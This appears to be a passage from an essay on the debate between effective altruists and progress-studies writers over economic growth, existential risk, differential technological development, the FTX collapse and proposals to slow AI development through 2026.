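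By the end, Daniel doubted that their main disagreement was about the limits to growth. He thought they more likely disagreed about whether enough people can do enough to reduce the risk and perhaps, in Crawford's case, about ethics. Crawford had described himself as a kind of enlightened egoist rather than an altruist. He cared more about actual people than possible ones and did not want people today to suffer for those who might never exist. He called this an unresolved paradox in his own mind and said he would probably discount the future differently if medicine could cure ageing. This position is his most consistent answer to ADS because it rejects the premise that ADS took from Cowen.

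Lukas Gloor, another participant, defended a similar view from within EA. He held that there is no single correct answer about the value of creating new people, so an altruist can coherently choose to help those who will exist anyway. Such an altruist may still care a great deal about extinction, because many living people want humanity to continue.

### The car on the highway

On 2 June, during this discussion, Crawford put questions to the forum in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021), where XR stands for existential risk. He pictured humanity in a car on the highway of progress. Both sides of the argument agree that the trip is good and that going faster would be better if the car does not crash. People worried about existential risk think the car is out of control and want better steering before anyone accelerates. Progress writers think it is already slowing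 down and want to speed it up again, with steering as a secondary concern. Other passengers are shouting to stop or turn round, and some are fighting for the wheel. Crawford thought a large part of the work of progress studies was persuading people that forward is the right direction, and he had never heard effective altruists discuss those other passengers.

One commenter improved on the metaphor by asking what sort of journey it was. On a road trip, time is short and the point is to see the sights, so a driver who is too careful sees very little. Someone moving house permanently has a lifetime to get there and mainly needs to arrive. The commenter thought progress writers tended to picture a road trip and longtermists a move. This difference in timescales explains why each side can find the other's level of caution absurd.

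The same commenter had not heard a satisfying explanation of why growth is urgent from anyone who refuses to discount the future and puts existential risk at a few percent or more. The commenter suggested three possible reasons: nobody can reduce the risk, as Cowen seemed to believe; temporary stagnation tends to become permanent, which would make it an existential risk too; or some people are better suited to working on progress. The commenter found the last very plausible but thought that Crawford and his circle usually claimed much more.

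Crawford mainly asked whether people worried about extinction would consider any sacrifice too great. If faster progress would end poverty a century earlier, giving that up for a slight reduction in risk looked to him like "Pascal's Mugging", the usual name for accepting a terrible bargain because it offers a tiny chance of a vast reward. He scaled down Bostrom's exchange rate of one percentage point of risk for ten million years of delay, and asked whether a reduction of 0.001 percent would be worth 10,000 years. One commenter said yes in the abstract, but added that almost anybody with a clever plan could claim a 0.001 percent chance of success. Another said that Bostrom himself does not follow total utilitarianism to such extremes, and refused to make arbitrarily large sacrifices of the present generation for tiny reductions in risk.

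Others denied that the chances were tiny. One thought that the AI safety community as a whole might reduce the total risk by about three percentage points. Another pointed out that a single donation to a referendum campaign almost never decides the vote either, though the campaign as a whole may well win. A third argued that the objection also applies to progress studies, because a researcher who expects to raise world growth by 0.0000001 percent can compound that over centuries and claim to be worth billions a year.

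Crawford also had the impression that some people who worried about extinction treated all new technology as bad until proven safe. ADS, who said they straddled the two communities, thought this was wrong. They expected the typical effective altruist to see economic progress as somewhat good, or at worst neutral, after accounting for existential risk. They also expected that person to want developers to make AI safe without halting everything else. Crawford replied that he was close to agreeing with all of it.

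A commenter in the same thread offered a small model that suggests why it is hard to settle whether progress is good on balance. In the model, the quality of the world's large projects varies along a bell curve. A good project adds value equal to the cube of its quality, but a bad one does harm equal to the seventh power, because destroying is easier than improving. If average quality is 0.6 standard deviations above zero, nearly three-quarters of projects do good, but a few very bad ones do so much harm that the average effect is about −1.1. At 0.7, the average effect is about +0.2. The commenter's graphs for "we should slow down" and "we should speed up" looked almost identical. Nobody can measure the quality of the world's projects to a tenth of a standard deviation, and the exponents were invented, so the model can't be used to decide which side is right. But it does show that two people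 could see the world in nearly the same way and still disagree about whether progress is good on balance.

### Whitaker's series and Collison's metal detector

In the autumn, Nick Whitaker took up Crawford's question in a series called *The Crux*. He explained in *Sequences* that he was working under a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, which supports longtermist projects. Although he belonged to the progress community, he did not think it was winning any arguments against EA. Much of the disagreement seemed to him to be about mood and emphasis, and he quoted Mike McCormick's quip that "Progress is EA for neoliberals."

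Whitaker thought the most fundamental practical disagreement between the two movements was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and that they had hardly discussed it. If AGI comes within a century and is safe, it will bring explosive growth, and progress enthusiasts can relax. If it comes and is likely to be unsafe, effective altruists have won the argument. Working on ordinary growth makes most sense if AGI is far off, which Whitaker thought was unlikely given the best estimates.

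However, he was using "likely" unusually, to mean any probability high enough not to feel Pascalian. He cited an estimate by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy that put the chance of AGI by 2100 at around 20 percent, which leaves an 80 percent chance that ordinary growth matters this century. He also cited two expert surveys that put the chance of AGI at 70 to 80 percent. If Davidson's estimate was right, progress writers had a strong reason to think about AI but much less reason to stop working on anything else.

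Whitaker's best argument for his side was that the worst dangers may be ones nobody has thought of. Most safety work would then target the wrong dangers, and the world would do better to build up wealth and good institutions so that it can react quickly. This gives Cowen's preference for institutions a reason that ADS's paraphrase lacked. The argument applies far better to a slow-moving danger, such as a new disease with a low death rate, than to one that leaves no time to react.

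Patrick Collison does not appear to have replied to ADS, but he had discussed EA in an earlier interview with Crawford. He compared it to a new kind of metal detector, very good at finding some metals that others miss, and said the world needs several kinds of detector. He doubted that EA's methods would have led David Hume to write *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Crawford broadly agreed. This is a reason not to put everyone on the same problem, and few effective altruists would object to it, but it doesn't help rank growth against survival. Cold Takes' *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, which Whitaker considered EA's best engagement with progress studies, puts Collison among the keenest believers in "rowing". Rowing means advancing science, technology and growth without a specific plan for improving lives, on the theory that people with more power to do what they want will improve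 their own lives.

### What a shared agenda would contain

Differential technological development seemed the obvious common ground, since its supporters want some technologies sooner and others later. One commenter on *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* said that progress does harm when a hazard arrives before the means of controlling it, and thought this a problem mainly for some AI research and for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Another said that no known technology could yet produce a biological weapon capable of killing most of the world's population, so delaying that ability would leave time for better defences, including widespread genetic sequencing. The same commenter thought efforts to slow AI would be diffuse and ineffective because others would develop it anyway, and that money would do more good in research on alignment and policy.

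Crawford liked the principle but could not tell what its supporters would do. Hartree had the same difficulty. He wrote in Max_Daniel's thread that any account of what to speed up and what to slow down is speculative, and he struggled to find public discussion of how far to take the policy. ADS doubted global coordination, but that doubt applied equally to their own answer to Crawford about the Bronze Age, which relied on an agreement between the United States and China.

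Neither side gave much detail. Crawford wanted a list of specific programmes that one movement would support and the other oppose. ADS thought progress studies lacked an applied agenda, but suggested only skilled immigration for it. Whitaker ended *The Crux* in December with a part on collaboration, where his suggestions for joint work included very cheap clean energy and faster vaccine development.

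Even with an agreed list, the two movements would still have had to decide where to put the next dollar. One commenter on Crawford's post noted that the world already spends about 2 percent of its output on research and development. Ord had suggested spending 0.1 percent on reducing existential risk, roughly a thousand times what it then received. On those figures, research and development received about twenty thousand times as much money as reducing existential risk. Another commenter would have put all of a few million dollars into existential risk, but not all of a few trillion, and did not know at what amount the answer would change.

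## Growth, safety and AI from 2022 to 2026

Whitaker had noticed in 2021 that the two movements hardly discussed AI with each other. Around June 2022, a LessWrong post called *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs* found that individual writers also rarely discussed AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, had devoted 28 of his 88 posts on Cold Takes mainly to the subject, but other bloggers in the same circle had written one or two posts about it out of hundreds, or none, even when they agreed that the danger was serious.

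### Why ADS left AI to others

The post counted ADS among those who agreed, because the May 2021 essay had put AI at about half of all existential risk. ADS replied in a comment that AI risk was important but that they had nothing smart to add. They explained that every couple of years they felt bad about staying out of the subject and spent a few days trying to learn more. Those attempts had persuaded them that they were bad enough at the subject to justify not working on it full-time. But they planned to write about whether the worst future anyone could engineer would be worse than the best would be good. The comment is undated, but another blogger's comment in the same thread is from 14 June 2022.

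This is a reasonable way to choose a career, and it is compatible with the essay's ranking of survival above growth. It also meant ADS wrote little about the largest risk in their own argument.

Cowen was hesitant too. In February 2022, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post, he wrote that rogue AI "makes my head hurt" because the topic is so complicated, and that he saw nuclear war as by far the greater large-scale risk. José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, had endorsed an argument that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in an unpredictable world, but he withdrew the endorsement in June 2022. He wrote that even an AI no cleverer than people would have the advantage of speed and numbers, like a Google that needed no meetings and worked a hundred times as fast.

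### A movement without an agreed moral theory

ADS had wanted progress writers to say which part of the case for survival they rejected. Adam Thierer, who had worked on technology policy for thirty years, thought the movement didn't need to agree on such questions. He wrote *Where is "Progress Studies" Going?*, apparently in 2022, after a conference in Austin on the moral foundations of progress studies. The utilitarians, effective altruists and individualists there all wanted to advance human well-being but disagreed about what it was. Thierer's only test for membership was a commitment to innovation and growth. He said the movement's enemies were stagnation and the precautionary principle, which requires inventors to prove that an invention will do good before anyone uses it.

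That basis is enough for a coalition that wants faster building permits. Agreeing on AI is harder, because someone can fully share Thierer's enthusiasm for growth and still want proof of safety for the one technology they think might kill everyone.

Someone, evidently Crawford, replied that debate about policy was welcome but that the movement needed some premises, which were that progress is real, desirable and possible. One commenter called this slogan mistaken and said that people should want differential progress. Asked for an example of slowing a harmful technology, the commenter cited nuclear non-proliferation, which slowed the spread of the weapons but not their invention; the conventions against biological weapons, which had only partly worked; and the restraint on genetic enhancement, even in China. The commenter added that anyone who can choose to accelerate a technology can also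 choose not to.

These examples partly answer Crawford's 2021 complaint that he could not tell what supporters of differential development would do. But none of the three had a large commercial market driving its development, as AI does.

### FTX and the money that never arrived

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major funder of EA, especially of work on existential risk. It collapsed in November 2022 and was found to have misused customers' deposits. About two years later, ADS wrote on the EA Forum, under the name AppliedDivinityStudies, what they wished they had said before the collapse. They criticized effective altruists, including themselves, for never estimating the odds that the promised money would fail to arrive, but they did not blame anyone for missing the fraud.

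ADS offered two rough ways to estimate FTX's prospects. The first was to look at similar companies. They counted four large failures among crypto exchanges and funds and guessed that about forty were of comparable size, which suggests a failure rate of one in ten. The second was to compare FTX's valuation with its supposed potential. Some people expected Bankman-Fried to become the world's first trillionaire, which would have required FTX to be worth about $2 trillion. Investors valued it at $32 billion, which implies a 1.6 percent chance of reaching that value. If the $2 trillion was ten years away and investors wanted a return of 10 percent a year, the implied chance rises to about 4 percent. But a much smaller FTX could still have paid for many grants, so the one-in-ten failure rate matters more to a charity deciding whether to hire staff.

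The post also revised ADS's view of expected value. In 2020 they had argued that an altruist should be indifferent to financial risk, because each extra dollar buys as much malaria prevention as the last. They now put more weight on the exceptions. A charity that receives $10 million one year and nothing the next has to lay people off, and cannot easily rebuild when the money returns. The best opportunities also run out. On a rough chart from Open Philanthropy, cost-effectiveness falls by about half each time spending rises tenfold. ADS doubted that AI safety had many organisations that could use a lot more money, so even someone who puts survival first has to consider what additional funding would achieve.

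One reader thought everyone had probably known that a young company in a volatile industry might fail. ADS replied that they recalled throwaway remarks about the money not being liquid yet, but very little analysis. Analysis would have mattered immediately, because a movement that expects a trillion dollars should fund far more projects this year than one that expects nothing. Another reader objected that the scandal was the theft, not the failure. That is true, but an honest bankruptcy would also have hurt charities that had planned around the money and people who had changed careers because of it.

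ADS did not think the collapse discredited EA's ideas. When a commenter compared disillusioned effective altruists to Catholics who lose their faith over the crimes of priests, ADS answered that EA had always been closer to Protestantism. They would have understood the disillusionment if someone had told them in 2018 that EA meant supporting whatever Dustin Moskovitz chose or Nick Bostrom thought right, but to them EA meant "reasoning from first principles, examining the empirical evidence, making decisions transparently".

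This is a fair account of EA's ideals, but it fits less well with ADS's own complaint about FTX, since a movement that had lived up to those ideals would have examined the evidence about one of its main donors. ADS said the episode made them take EA's questions more personally, because they no longer felt that some hidden group of powerful people was making sure things went well.

### Collier and Crawford on AI

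In June 2024, Clara Collier and Crawford compared the two movements by email in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* for *Asterisk*, the magazine Collier edits. Collier, who spoke for EA, is close to being a utilitarian but is not a longtermist. She said she had no idea what the world would look like in a million years and no good way to influence it. She worried instead about technology that might arrive within a few decades.

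If AI might kill people who are alive today, the case for caution doesn't depend on a zero discount rate or any view about the unborn, which were much of what ADS and Crawford had argued about in 2021. Crawford again described himself as an enlightened egoist, who wants a world of progress for himself and everyone he cares about. An egoist also has good reason to avoid a catastrophe in his own lifetime.

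But leaving out future generations also greatly shortens the delay that a given reduction in risk would justify. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, and each death counts equally, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, removing that percentage point would justify a delay of only about sixteen months. Bostrom's figure was more than ten million years. The assumption about AI is far too generous, and a realistic one would justify a longer delay, but still one far shorter than Bostrom's.

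They disagreed about whether anyone can estimate the risk. Crawford said that progress writers tend to invoke Knightian uncertainty, the idea that some situations contain too many unknowns for probabilities to mean anything. Collier had doubts about "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, because one person may use it to mean human extinction and another a future in which AI keeps humans in a pleasant nature reserve. But she thought it was a very strong claim that nobody can predict anything about AI, since most of the arguments start from systems that already exist. Refusing to name a number doesn't avoid the decision, since Crawford's own list of acceptable safety measures implies a judgement about how large the danger is.

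He wanted developers to test models thoroughly before release, monitor them in use and adopt something like responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. He also wanted society to harden itself against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them. He opposed any new agency whose approval AI systems would need before release, and any licensing of chips, computing clusters or training runs. He thought a global system to track them seemed draconian.

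Collier had no fixed position for or against any particular measure. She thought competent regulators could be good for an industry, as in aviation, but conceded that overregulating American nuclear power had been a terrible mistake and that AI safety advocates could easily repeat it.

Crawford and Collier were closer on differential technological development than the 2021 discussions would suggest. Crawford agreed that people can and should steer progress, not just speed it up or slow it down, but he found it hard to know where to steer. Collier noted that when Bostrom introduced the idea, he thought the world might need to build AGI faster to protect itself from self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford took this as a sign of how hard prediction is. He feared that without detailed work on specific fields, the principle would turn into general calls to pause, and he thought this was already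 happening with AI. Collier stressed that steering also means building things, such as wastewater monitoring for viruses and better security for DNA synthesis.

Far-UVC light, which kills germs in the air, appealed to both movements. Effective altruists want it as a defence against engineered pandemics. Collier guessed that progress writers would want it because ordinary respiratory disease reduces productivity, and about two days later Crawford made the same argument in a tweet.

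Crawford treated safety as part of progress: "Risk is real, and reducing it is a crucial aspect of progress." His model was Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that spent decades around 1900 devising tests and standards for electrical parts, firefighting equipment and building materials, which greatly reduced the number of fires. He compared it to METR, which evaluates AI models. The comparison works well for failures that people survive and learn from, but Crawford himself had pointed out in 2021 that an AI catastrophe might not allow a second attempt.

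He did supply much of the applied agenda that ADS had found missing. It covered neglected technologies such as geothermal energy and supersonic flight, reform of permits and drug approval, and a culture that teaches and celebrates industrial achievement. It also included more immigration by talented people, the one proposal ADS had made. He did not say how much growth he would give up for safety, the question ADS had put to Cowen.

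### Thiel and the narrowing of progress to AI

Peter Thiel had long argued that stagnation leads to disaster. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the EA Forum, reconstructs a religious version of this argument without endorsing or criticising it. In this version, the Antichrist promises peace and safety but brings a stagnant world government. On this view, AI is the only promising way out of stagnation, so the Antichrist will try to slow it down, as effective altruists want to do.

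ADS questioned the step about AI in a late comment, which linked to their longer notes. The post had relied on Thiel's remark to the *New York Times* that "If you don't have A.I., wow, there's just nothing going on." Thiel gave that interview in June 2025, so the comment dates from that summer or later. ADS read the remark as a criticism. They quoted another interview in which Thiel said that "technology" in the 1960s meant new medicines, spaceships, supersonic planes and the Green Revolution in farming as well as computers. He said the word had since come to mean only information technology and might now narrow to AI alone. Thiel saw this narrowing as part of the stagnation and worried that it would leave power with a few companies.

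The quotations support ADS's reading, and the post itself cites Thiel's doubt that AI is big enough to end the stagnation. But Thiel can regret that only AI is advancing and still think that stopping it would leave no progress at all. He also said that no growth would be even more dangerous than developing dangerous technologies. ADS's correction weakens the claim that Thiel sees AI as humanity's one hope, but not his main objection to slowing it. In the comment, ADS discussed what Thiel meant but not whether he was right.

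### Pacing the frontier

How much growth a slowdown would sacrifice depends on how much AI would bring. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, expected the gains to come gradually. He began with the "cost disease" described by the economists William Baumol and William Bowen, in which the least productive sectors take up a growing share of the economy. Much output already comes from inefficient sectors, often run or subsidised by governments, and Cowen expected them to adopt AI slowly and use it badly.

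If AI lets 30 percent of an economy grow at 10 percent a year while the rest grows at 1 percent, total growth is 3.7 percent. If the slow sectors' share later rises from 70 to 85 percent, total growth falls to about 2.4 percent, even though the AI-driven sectors are still growing at 10 percent. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of explosive growth, but a much weaker reason to feel reassured about safety, because a hospital's reluctance to change its software does not slow down someone using AI to design a virus.

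In August 2025 John Collison, Patrick's brother and co-founder of Stripe, put the case against delay to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Collison 2025), he took up Amodei's suggestion that AI might bring growth of 10 percent a year, which would double an economy in a little over seven years. He asked whether the big risk was therefore that bad regulation would slow progress and deprive people of its benefits. Amodei answered that he understood the stakes because family members had died of diseases that became curable a few years later.

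A year later, people inside the industry, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. They did so in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to the government because any company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, even though all of them might prefer a slower race. ADS had raised the same difficulty about differential development in 2021, but for countries rather than companies.

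The policy writer Dean W. Ball, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Somebody who fears stagnation could accept that. Using AI to design better AI might make progress too fast for anyone to control, and whether companies should restrict it is a harder question.

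The pro-progress writer Pethokoukis (2026) said in *FP! Week In Review #43* that he favoured continued AI progress. He had long doubted that governments would do much to delay it, given political polarisation, competition with China and the size of the possible benefits, but by the start of August he thought fear of self-improving AI might bring a slowdown. In September, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), Amodei called the speed of development a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

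Cowen challenged people who worry about AI to turn their fears into predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic, and that some of it, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, had paid off well. Cowen's challenge is useful for claims about jobs, profits or the pace of development, but it is a poor test of the fear of extinction. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful and then very dangerous has reason to buy the same shares as an optimist, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.
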